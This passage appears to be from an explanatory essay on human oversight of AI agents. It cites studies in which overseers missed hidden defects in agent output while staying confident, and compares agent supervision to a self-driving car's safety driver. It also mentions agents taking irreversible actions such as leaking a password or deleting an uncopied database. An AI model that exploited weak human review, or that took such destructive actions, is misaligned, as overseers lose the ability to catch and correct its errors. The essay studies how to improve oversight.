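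Keeping people busy with the task doesn't guarantee that they will find mistakes either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were just as confident on tasks where people tended to miss the defect as on tasks where people tended to catch it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that set out the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. Similarly, a safety driver can watch the road and still misjudge what the car will do.

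An agent differs from the Tempe car in an important way because it can stop before a risky command and wait as long as the user needs. A car at 43 mph travels 63 feet every second while its driver decides. Users can also undo much of what an agent does, such as edits to files whose earlier versions they have kept. People approving an agent's actions often get too many prompts, while Vasquez got none until 0.2 seconds before the impact. Supervising an agent becomes more like her job when the user lets it run and steps in only if something looks wrong. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experienced users move in this direction, approving more automatically but also interrupting more often. That is reasonable for work they can undo, but the agent should stop and ask before an action that can't be undone, such as one that would leak a password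 or delete a database that has no copy.
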